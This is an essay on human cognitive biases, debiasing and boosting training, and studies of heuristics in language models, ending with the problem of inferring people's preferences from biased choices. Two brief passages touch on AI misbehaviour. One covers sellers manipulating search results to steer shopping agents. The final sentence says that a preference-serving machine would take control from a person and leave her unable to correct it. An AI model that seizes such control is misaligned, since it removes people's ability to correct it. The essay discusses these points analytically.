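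The video explained each bias, acted out examples and suggested remedies. In the game, players acted as a detective and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, the game showed them how biased their decisions had been and gave them practice problems. The researchers measured bias on a scale from 0 to 100 before the training, immediately after it, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

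| Training | Reduction in bias straight afterwards | Reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

These are large effects for an hour or less of training, and most of the improvement remained months later. But every participant received some training, so the experiments can't show how much people would have improved just by taking a similar test again. In addition, about a fifth of those who finished the laboratory session missed the follow-up. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable, because both groups took the same tests.

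That comparison matters for anyone who hopes to think better by reading about biases. In the first experiment, people who watched the video were better at recognising and naming the biases straight afterwards, scoring 69 out of 100 compared with 59 for those who played the game. But the game reduced bias more than twice as much as the video did. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that practice and personal feedback made the difference, but say more research is needed.

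Besides pointing out errors, the game taught the conjunction rule, the greater reliability of large samples, and how to test a suspected cause by changing only that. These are competences, so the best result for debiasing comes from a game that was partly a boost.

A debiasing course also depends on having the right norm. Robyn Dawes argued that a person's own choice is evidence about other people's choices. If he was right, a course that trained people never to project their own choices onto others would make their guesses worse, and a test that counted all projection as bias would score this as an improvement.

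### Does the training carry over to real decisions?

Psychologists had long suspected that trained people avoid a bias only when something reminds them of it. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this on students at HEC Paris, a French business school. The school offered them the detective game from the first experiment as free training in managerial decisions. Some played it before solving a business case in class, and others were due to play it afterwards. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

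The case put each student in charge of a motor racing team that had to decide whether to race on a cold day. The story and the prize money favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and on its own it showed no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, showed the races without a failure. Students had to compare the two graphs to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The researchers adapted the case from "Carter Racing", a 1988 teaching case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

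Of the 108 untrained students, 72.2 percent chose to race, the worse option, compared with 58.8 percent of the 182 trained ones. Sellier and colleagues write that trained students were 29 percent less likely to choose it, but these figures show a drop of 13.4 percentage points, or about 19 percent of the untrained rate. A school would have to train seven or eight students to change one decision, and most trained students still chose to race.

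The students chose their own training sessions, so better decision makers might have signed up earlier. The trained group did score slightly higher on a test of whether people question their first answer. The effect remained after adjusting for this score and for grades, and it also appeared among students who trained within a few days before or after the case. These checks are reassuring, though random assignment would have been better.

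The evidence that the training's effect lasted is weaker. Among the 57 students who had trained at least six weeks earlier, 63.2 percent chose to race. That is 9 percentage points below the untrained group, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

The students' written reasons are also less encouraging than their decisions. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but they did not give significantly more arguments against it. Nor did they pay more attention to temperature, which was the reason to withdraw, though the coders' scale did not separate good arguments about temperature from bad ones and so may have hidden a difference. Still, the training seems to have made students less keen on the obvious option without making them much better at finding what was wrong with it. A boost for this problem would be a simple instruction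 to look at the races without a failure as well as those with one.

### Teaching people to count

In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two ways of teaching people to solve problems like the mammography problem. They wrote computer tutorials that took less than two hours. One taught people to pick out the probabilities in a problem and put them into Bayes's rule. The other taught them to turn the probabilities into natural frequencies by filling in a grid of cases or drawing a tree. A tree for the mammography problem would start with 1,000 women, divide them into those with and without cancer, and then divide each group by test result.

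People trained in either method could apply it to new problems about equally well, but those who had learned to use frequencies solved more problems right after training and kept more of the skill weeks later. This is plausible because someone who forgets the formula's denominator has no easy way to work it out, while someone who remembers to start with 1,000 people can work out the remaining steps.

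Both groups in the experiment learned a method for getting the right answer, and neither simply learned to beware of base-rate neglect, so the result isn't a win for boosting over debiasing, as is sometimes claimed. It shows that some methods are easier to learn and remember than others, and Gigerenzer's research on formats had predicted which of the two would be easier. The participants also knew that they were solving probability problems, so the experiment didn't test whether they would think of drawing a tree in a hospital or a committee meeting.

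### A decision tree for chest pain

Gigerenzer's group also teaches whole procedures. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short list of yes-or-no questions in which every question can end the search. Its best-known use is in deciding which patients with a suspected heart attack should go to a coronary care unit. Doctors at a hospital in Michigan were sending about 90 percent of patients with severe chest pain there, which filled the unit with people who didn't need it. In 1997 Lee Green and David Mehr described a tree for the decision:

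1. Does the patient's electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the trace that often shifts when the heart lacks blood? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If not, go to question 2.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, give the patient an ordinary bed. If so, go to question 3.
3. Does the patient have any of a few other signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, choose the coronary care unit. If not, choose an ordinary bed.

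A patient with a normal ST segment, chest pain and an earlier heart attack goes to the coronary care unit after three questions. If the ST segment has changed, the patient goes there after the first question, and no other information can alter the decision. The tree is therefore noncompensatory, like take-the-best.

The hospital had also tried a chart of about fifty probabilities based on a statistical model. The tree caught more heart attacks than the doctors had, with fewer false alarms, and did at least as well as the chart. Green and Mehr compared them on fewer than a hundred patients, so the result shows that a simple tree can compete with a complex model, but a hospital would want far more evidence before relying on this tree.

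After the researchers took the chart away, the doctors still made better decisions than they had before using it. They had apparently learned which signs to look for. The chart had worked as a boost by Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test.

The designer of a tree has to decide which mistakes matter more. These three questions, asked in this order, allow four possible trees, because each of the first two questions can end the search on either a yes or a no. Under the most cautious tree, a patient goes to the unit after a yes to any question, and under the strictest, only after three yeses. The most cautious tree misses the fewest heart attacks but gives the most false alarms. A list of biases would not help a doctor choose among the four, since the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a heart attack compared with filling a bed unnecessarily.

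### An hour's training for forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, entered a forecasting tournament run by the same agency that paid for the detective games. Its volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events around the world. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a training course that took less than an hour.

The course combined both approaches. It warned people about errors such as overconfidence and taught them procedures such as starting from how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates, and reviewing old forecasts for mistakes. In 2016 Welton Chang, Mellers, Tetlock and a colleague reported that trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones in each of four years.

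They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 55 percent to something that then happens scores (1 − 0.55)², or about 0.20. To score 10 percent lower, about 0.18, she would have had to say 57 percent. The gain is small for any one forecast, but it takes very little to achieve and adds up over hundreds of them.

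This is some of the best evidence that training helps, because the researchers randomly assigned it and scored the forecasts against real events. The trained group's forecasts were closer to what happened, whether Kahneman or Gigerenzer had the right norm. But the researchers called the course "debiasing" and could not say which parts worked, so the study doesn't show whether the warnings or the procedures improved the forecasts. The questions also had answers within about a year, which gave forecasters feedback that people judging the risk of extinction will never get.

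### What the Center for Applied Rationality taught

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the workshop organisation that grew out of LessWrong, tried to measure its own results. For *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Keys surveyed people about a week before a four-day workshop and again about a year later. Of the 196 who filled in the first survey, 135 filled in the second.

The survey tested four reasoning problems. In one, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Participants had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Anne is married she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. Before the workshop 34 percent got this right, and a year later 43 percent did, but the difference could well be chance. Keys gave each problem to half the participants before the workshop and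 to the other half afterwards so that nobody would see the same one twice, and this made the groups small.

The other three problems tested calibration, anchoring and framing effects. Participants showed no significant bias on these even before the workshop, so there may have been none to remove, or the groups may have been too small to detect it. The organisation's founders had learned their psychology from a catalogue of errors, but it could not show that it had reduced any of them.

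People reported more change in how they worked. The largest improvement, 0.45 standard deviations, was in how they approached projects, such as planning tasks, anticipating obstacles and finishing what they started. That is enough to move an average participant to about the 67th percentile of the original group. They also said they found a useful new technique every 59 days instead of every 98. Their income and working hours did not change.

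The study had no control group, because that would have meant making people who wanted to attend wait a year. The answers were mostly self-reports, and Keys admits that people who had been taught to plan for obstacles would know that saying they did so was the desirable answer. If the 61 people who didn't reply had not changed, the effects would be only 69 percent as large. The first tenth of people to reply also reported about three times as much improvement as the rest, so enthusiasm for the workshop probably affected some of the answers. Dan, a CFAR staff member, wrote on LessWrong that CFAR used such psychological scales mainly as a sanity check on whether the workshops were doing anything.

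The study is better evidence of what CFAR taught than of how well it worked. The workshops taught implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "when I sit down at my desk, I will open the draft". They also taught people to spend five minutes by the clock trying to solve any important problem they noticed. Both are simple procedures, and the second has a stopping rule. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff include helping people carry out their goals among the purposes of boosts. So by 2014, much of what CFAR did was already boosting, although LessWrong still mostly described its subject as overcoming bias.

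### What a list of biases is good for

LessWrong's interest in biases was useful because it gave members a shared vocabulary for criticising an argument without attacking the person who made it, and it persuaded some of them that their reasoning needed work. A doctor who thinks she already understands test results has no reason to learn about natural frequencies until someone shows her that she gets the results wrong. Yudkowsky's tutorial began with doctors' mistakes and then taught readers to use natural frequencies by counting women.

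A list of biases is a poor way to teach people to reason. Yudkowsky reported in 2006 that warning people about hindsight bias hardly changed their answers, and the later experiments with videos and games confirmed that people can improve more at naming biases than at avoiding them. His chapter for people who study existential risks describes ten kinds of error at length but gives much less advice on what to do instead. Natural frequencies, which he already knew about, would have been an obvious addition.

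The two schools disagree least about teaching. In *Boosting decision-making skills*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development says that boosting assumes people can make much better decisions than many believe. Stanovich's Meliorists, who include the researchers on biases, also think that people could reason better than they do. They blame errors more on the reasoner, and less on the format of the problem, than advocates of boosting do, but both schools could use the same lesson to teach a doctor to read a mammogram correctly.

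The schools would still differ in how they teach shortcuts that usually work. Someone who has learned about anchoring, projection and reliance on recognition only as errors can't tell when to trust them. If she has to guess how many colleagues would support a proposal and knows only her own opinion, she may dismiss that opinion as a source of bias, even though it is her only evidence.

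## Are the shortcuts of language models defects or adaptations?

Debiasing and boosting are both meant for people, who already have shortcuts. Early writers on AI risk mostly expected machines to have fewer. Muehlhauser and Salamon, for example, thought that programmers could write a machine much closer to *Homo economicus* than people are. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that an AI able to improve itself would try to become more rational, because an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. He accepted that, with limited computing power, it could only approximate full rationality.

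In both accounts, either a programmer or the machine itself chooses how the machine will reason. A language model instead acquires its methods through training. It is a neural network that learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Nobody programs Bayes's rule or anchoring into it. It may still learn shortcuts during training, and researchers have looked for them with the methods of both schools.

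### GPT-3 and the textbook problems

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave 12 well-known problems to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The model made the most common human mistake on the hospital problem and ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". But it got the cab problem roughly right and picked the correct cards in the Wason selection task. Six of its 12 answers were correct, and the other six were mistakes that people commonly make.

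GPT-3 made odd mistakes when researchers made small changes to the problems. In the cab problem, every cab is blue or green, yet GPT-3 gave a 20 percent chance that the cab in the accident was black. When the researchers listed the four cards in a different order, GPT-3 chose the wrong ones. They also garbled a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball until it made no sense, and GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong answer of 10 cents.

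People who get the Linda problem wrong don't usually make mistakes like these. Binz and Schulz suspected that GPT-3's training text included the famous problems, or similar ones. If so, GPT-3 may have reproduced an error described in that text, which wouldn't show that it judges by resemblance. So they also gave it more than 13,000 choices between gambles. It did better than chance but worse than people, and showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in such choices.

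### Bias tests on newer models

Language models have largely stopped making the textbook errors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make them on the classic tests. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8 percent of judgements, compared with 58.5 percent for people. But newer models have probably also been trained on more text about the Linda problem, the classic test of this rule, so new scenarios are a better test.

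Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, wrote 220 scenarios with the help of psychologists and collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. They tested for eight biases, and between 17.8 and 57.3 percent of answers fitted the bias being tested. Larger models tended to show less bias. Adding detail to the question reduced most biases but worsened one, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character.

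Some of Knipper and colleagues' scenarios have a clear right answer. In one, the first surgeon has an 11 percent mortality rate and the second an 83 percent success rate, so anyone who prefers the second has misread the numbers. Other scenarios rest on what Gigerenzer calls narrow norms. In one, an electrician and a therapist stand together, and one of them wears overalls and boots. Knipper and colleagues count it as bias to guess that the other is the therapist, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be. The two are equally likely only before one sees the clothes. Electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so by Bayes's rule the "biased" answer is more probable, and a model that learned to avoid it would be worse at guessing people's jobs.

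*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether language models err in the same direction as people. It gave seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in something that should not matter, such as a stray number. The bias score is the shift in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the answer scale. It is positive if the answer moved the way people's answers do. A scale with 11 options has a length of 10, so a shift of two options towards the stray number gives a score of 0.2.

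Only anchoring moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's. For framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and sticking with a failing plan, all seven models moved in the opposite direction. With just five scenarios per bias, only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Still, a manager who assumed that a model shares people's biases and corrected for them could easily make its answers worse.

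The heuristics-and-biases programme gives researchers a ready-made list of biases to test for, but the list comes from studies of people. *CogBias* (2026), a study of biases in language models, describes ecological rationality as a rival view. On that view, researchers would start from the environment in which a model learned.

### Predicting errors from the training text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted what a language model would find hard by asking what problem it had to solve during training, an approach they borrowed from other work in cognitive science and biology. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and has a better memory for places than the scrub jay, which depends less on buried seeds. Language models are trained to predict the next word in text from the internet, so the researchers expected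 them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text.

One test of GPT-4 used a simple code that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Someone who knows the rule can decode any message equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely string of words. In one case, a message about "Copyright Users" came out as "Prophetic Users".

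They explain this with Bayes's rule:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

If the model could decode perfectly, the first term on the right would be zero for every answer except the correct one, and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose it decodes imprecisely and has two candidates. The correct one fits the coded letters 20 times better, but the wrong one is 100 times more common in ordinary text. Multiplying the two terms then favours the wrong answer by 5 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

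The frequency of the task mattered too. Online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, which makes it about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of 2, and GPT-4 was much better at the shift of 13. Arithmetic showed the same pattern. GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It answered 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

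These predictions are stronger than a label attached to an error afterwards, because the researchers derived them from the training task and separately measured how common each task and sentence was. Without such measurements, the ecological explanation would have the fault that Gigerenzer found in representativeness. It could account for almost any mistake, because the training text is so large that one could always find something in it that fits.

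### City sizes again

Results are more mixed on a task close to Gigerenzer's own. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten fairly small models which of two cities had more people, which of two rivers was longer, and similar questions about eight other subjects. They also asked each model for the figures, such as the length of each river.

The models would have been right more often if they had compared their own figures. They erred partly because they preferred famous names. In a sample where the more famous option was the larger one exactly half the time, the models were up to about 1.25 times as likely to be right when it was the larger one as when it was the smaller. This preference resembles the recognition heuristic, which often works outside such a balanced sample.

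The order of the names had a larger effect than fame. The worst-affected model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger option appeared in the position it favoured. The order of the names is unrelated to the length of a river, so it's hard to see this preference as an adaptation to the question. Perhaps the models learned it from a pattern in how people write comparisons, but the experiment didn't test that. Even relying on fame was poor judgement by ecological standards if the model could have produced more accurate figures in a few extra words.

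Lehmann and colleagues also found that some small models produced more accurate figures than much larger ones but still chose worse. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their figures more when those figures were accurate, while models with 7 or 8 billion did not. So the larger models were better at choosing when to use a shortcut, which is the ability that Gigerenzer's adaptive toolbox requires and that his critics found hard to explain in people.

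### Heuristics that nobody wrote

Gigerenzer and his colleagues designed take-the-best themselves and then tested it. Researchers can also find out whether a heuristic suits an environment by training a network there and seeing what it learns. In meta-learning, they train a network on thousands of small problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. They can also limit the network's resources, such as by penalising it for the amount of information needed to describe its internal settings.

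*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a review of this research, describes such a network learning to choose between pairs of options. When it had information about which cues mattered most, it learned to decide by a single cue, much as take-the-best does. When it had information about the direction of each cue, it learned to weight the cues equally, which amounts to tallying. Parpart and colleagues had derived both rules mathematically from strong prior assumptions, but here the same network could learn either one through training.

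In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) trained a family of networks under a resource-rational objective to choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain payoffs, like two slot machines. They found that differences between the networks resembled differences between people. This suggests that some people may follow a heuristic almost every time and others only occasionally because they have different resources, even if their environment is the same.

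These networks learned from artificial problems. To make the problems more realistic, Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues had a language model invent categorization tasks, then trained a separate network on them (*Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models*, 2024). This network matched people's behaviour in two experiments better than seven other models did.

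Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) extended this to 15 experiments in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*. They collected about 10,000 invented relationships between two quantities, such as calories eaten and body weight. About 75 percent were straight lines, mostly rising ones. A network trained on them learned rising lines more easily than falling ones, as people do. When it had to continue a pattern beyond the data it had seen, its mean squared difference from people's answers was 0.022, compared with 0.042 for a similar network trained on hand-designed relationships.

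So an apparent bias towards rising lines may be a sensible expectation in a world where most relationships have that shape. The language model learned from text written by people, so its invented tasks could reflect what people expect more than what the world is like, but the researchers compared the tasks with real data sets and found similar statistics. These results support the idea that realistic training can produce human-like shortcuts, but don't show that the shortcuts in a general language model are equally well suited to the jobs people give it.

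### Do larger models and longer reasoning remove the shortcuts?

The heuristics-and-biases programme does not clearly predict how scale affects a model's errors. A larger model should err less if the errors come from too little capacity, but if they come from imitating biased writers, it might imitate those writers better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* cites conflicting findings on anchoring. In one study, larger and reasoning models were less prone to it, while in another it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step.

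The training-task explanation predicts more specifically that the gap between likely and unlikely answers will shrink as models improve and reappear when the task gets harder. As a model decodes more precisely, fewer wrong answers remain plausible, so how common they are in ordinary text matters less.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found much the same pattern in o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, such as sorting words in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. But when the sorting was made harder by using only words that began with the letter i, o1 did better on alphabetical order, the common version. On the coded messages, its accuracy still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely.

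Other tests of the code suggest that models had partly memorised it. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was equally accurate on the first three letters of its answer only when the message was in English words and the shift was 3, as in the famous Caesar cipher. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating better instructions, such as how to count past the end of the alphabet. The method helped most with the rarer shifts.

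GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 are now old models, and a model that can write and run a short program can decode any shift cipher without error. The cipher is useful mainly because it makes the effect of training easy to measure. More capable models may show the same effect only on tasks that are hard for them.

Longer reasoning helps on some questions but not on others. In the comparisons of cities and rivers, models of every size made more use of their own figures when they reasoned step by step. On Kraishan's management decisions, reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered at once. This is a weak test of long reasoning, because GPT-5.1 wrote only about 117 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning however much it was allowed. An instruction to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, but with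 so few scenarios the result could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

Longer reasoning may even make answers worse. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, an agent unsure how reliable its evidence is should stop after a few of the best cues. Under a further condition, it would make the same choices as take-the-best. To test the idea, Bogdan asked seven language models questions with no reliable way to check the answer, such as one-off forecasts and ethical dilemmas, and varied how long they reasoned. Accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points with longer reasoning, but there was no such loss on questions with definite answers.

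This looks like a less-is-more effect, but the evidence is preliminary. The effect was clear in the mid-sized models, weaker in the two most advanced ones, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Accuracy is also hard to define when the question is which of two patients should get the only ventilator.

### What to test before release

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to convert laboratory results from one unit to another. A tester who sees shortcuts as defects might put an irrelevant number in the patient's notes and check whether the model's answer shifts towards that number. This test is worth running, but the hospital would learn very little from a test for loss aversion.

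A tester who thinks of the shortcuts as adaptations would ask how the hospital's work differs from the text the model learned from. She would compare a common conversion with a rare one that needs the same arithmetic, and ordinary results with unusual but possible ones. The second comparison matters because a model that leans towards likely answers would tend to go wrong on the most abnormal results, where an error could do the most harm. If the model got everything right, she would make the problems harder until it made mistakes. She could also count the tokens it used. In one of the 2024 tests, o1 was almost perfect at forming both common and rare kinds of acronym, but it used far more tokens on the rare kind.

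This approach has practical limits because developers often don't publish their training text, so outsiders have to estimate from the internet what was common in it. McCoy and colleagues also left out the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions, and that stage may matter much more for recent models than it did for GPT-4.

### When a well-fitted shortcut does harm

Calling a shortcut an adaptation explains where it came from but doesn't show that it is safe. McCoy and colleagues themselves compare these shortcuts to the human taste for fatty food. A language model's shortcuts fit the task of predicting text, but people use the model for other tasks. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level had learned a behavior that always worked in training.

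This can go wrong even in recent models, for example when they search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about invented people and events and a small collection of documents to search. The first page of results always included one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, and they varied which came first. Each model could make only three calls, each to run a search or open a document.

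Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Anthropic's Opus 5 and by 45.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the ten models instead received all the evidence in full at the start, Xiao and Yu detected an effect of order in only one of them.

The experimenters call the effect anchoring, but an ecological explanation is at least as plausible. Search engines are designed to put the best result first, so position is usually a valid cue. A model that has searched once, read one document on each side and run out of calls has little else to settle the conflict with. The experimenters had made the cue invalid, but nothing on the page showed this.

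The label also covers two different failures. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right answer, but it was wrong 43 percent of the time when it didn't open that document. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the document and still adopted the wrong answer in 69 percent of those trials. An instruction to read both sides might therefore help Opus 5 but would do little for GPT-5.6 Sol.

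A test for sunk costs gave another reason not to assume that models err for the same reasons as people. Several models were less likely to change their search strategy after seeing a record of failed work than after seeing an equally long record of neutral work. In people, a well-known cause of this effect is feeling responsible for the earlier decision. But describing the failed work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

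Outside the laboratory, other people can manipulate the order of search results. Xiao and Yu cite research by Ye and colleagues on how coordinated search entries and web pages can influence which products such agents recommend. This is what Stanovich calls a hostile environment, and it gets worse as more people use agents, because sellers gain more from exploiting the cues that agents trust. A developer who tested an agent only on search results that nobody had manipulated would find that trusting the first result worked well.

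## How should a machine learn what people want if their choices are heuristic?

An agent that searches and shops for someone has to be right about what she wants as well as which results to trust. Few people could write out their preferences in full, so researchers try to infer them from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation. Developers of language models use a related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a model on those comparisons to predict which answers people prefer.

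Someone has to decide which choices express a preference and which are mistakes. A woman who smokes every day may wish she could stop, so a program could predict every cigarette she smokes and still be wrong about what she values.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision, and says that Fred's volition is to have box B. In another example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week of thought. A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent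 extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds better self-control to these conditions.

This is close to the view of heuristics as defects. It assumes that people choose badly because they lack knowledge, time or self-control, and the approach is to imagine what they would want if they had more of each. That works for Fred, because nobody disputes which box holds the diamond. It works less well for someone who uses a simple rule because she has little data, since thinking faster wouldn't give her more. A shortcut can also be part of what a person wants. A man who orders the same lunch every day may like not having to think about lunch, and it isn't obvious that a version of him with unlimited time to think should choose for him.

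Yudkowsky saw part of this danger. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person supposed to have it. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might find the wishes of a far more intelligent Fred incomprehensible. Yudkowsky advised people never to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a mathematical puzzle. Enough education might turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, but it would be odd to say that the hunter-gatherer had wanted to solve the puzzle all along.

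### Mistaking a habit for a preference

Yudkowsky described the method of extrapolation only as "something complicated". Researchers who build working systems need an explicit link between wants and choices, and most use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its utility:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · U(a))

U(a) is the utility of option a, and β measures how consistently the person picks better options. If β is 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. With two options, a program can work backwards from her choices to her preferences:

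U(A) − U(B) = (1/β) · ln(P(A)/P(B))

Suppose a woman orders lunch through an app that always lists café A above café B. She likes B's food slightly more, by 0.5 units, but she is usually in a hurry and taps the top name. Over 100 days she orders from A 90 times. With β set to 1, the program calculates a preference of ln(90/10), or about 2.2 units, in favour of A. The direction is wrong, and the size is more than four times too large. Another 900 days of the same behaviour would only narrow the uncertainty around this wrong estimate. If the app had listed B first, she would have ordered from B 90 times, and the program would have inferred an equally strong preference for B.

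The Boltzmann model allows for mistakes but treats them as random noise, so it can't represent a mistake that someone makes in the same direction every day.

Take-the-best causes a different problem. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) contrasts it with weighted addition, which lets lesser cues outweigh the main one. A man who compares flats by rent, and considers the commute only if the rents are equal, will take a flat that is £5 a month cheaper even if it is 40 minutes further from his office. A program that assumes weighted addition will infer that he values £5 a month more than a commute 40 minutes shorter, although he never compared the two.

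Something similar may happen when people rate the answers of language models. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that people gave longer responses higher ratings, and that length mattered more in text than in audio. Readers may want long answers, or they may treat length as a sign of care. The difference between text and audio suggests that people don't place a fixed value on length itself, though listeners also have good reason to prefer short answers because they can't skim.

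### Writing the bias into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, gave a program explicit models of false beliefs and impatience. They modeled impatience with hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so a person takes $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30 and takes the $100.

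Evans and colleagues' program observed someone walking through a small grid of streets to find a meal. She ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts. But on the day she reached the café, she took a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop, as someone who expected to give in to temptation might. The program gave a 59 percent probability that she preferred the café.

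Of 50 people, 54 percent agreed with the program that she preferred the café. The margin of error is 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split and only weakly supports the program. The route also has other explanations. If there was a closed noodle shop along the way, she may have been heading there because she thought it was open.

The model also assumes that her real preference is the one she would have without discounting. That seems right if she regrets the doughnuts. But someone who has often seen promised rewards fail to arrive has good reason to take the earlier one, and a program that corrected for her impatience would override a reasonable choice.

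### Why simplicity can't separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program can't learn a person's preferences and errors together by looking for the simplest explanation of everything she does. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where her policy π is what she would do in every situation.

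For the woman ordering lunch, at least three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and she always succeeds.
- She hates doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever her reward function was.

More observation can't rule these out, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the program already has her whole policy. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these three add only a few lines to that. A realistic one must add much more, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations.

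They prove that the absurd explanations are nearly as short as possible, if the programming language is reasonable. They offer only informal arguments that realistic explanations are longer, but another part of their result doesn't depend on that claim. For every realistic pair of p and R, there is a reversed pair of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite wishes and acts against them. So simplicity can't determine even whether she likes or dislikes something.

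People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which nobody could learn from behaviour alone. The psychologists' dispute over norms thus becomes a dispute over which planner to assume, meaning which model of how people turn wishes into choices. Someone who calls an answer a bias will infer different wishes from it than someone who calls it a sensible reading of the question.

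Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from her. If it had misjudged those preferences, she would no longer be able to correct it.

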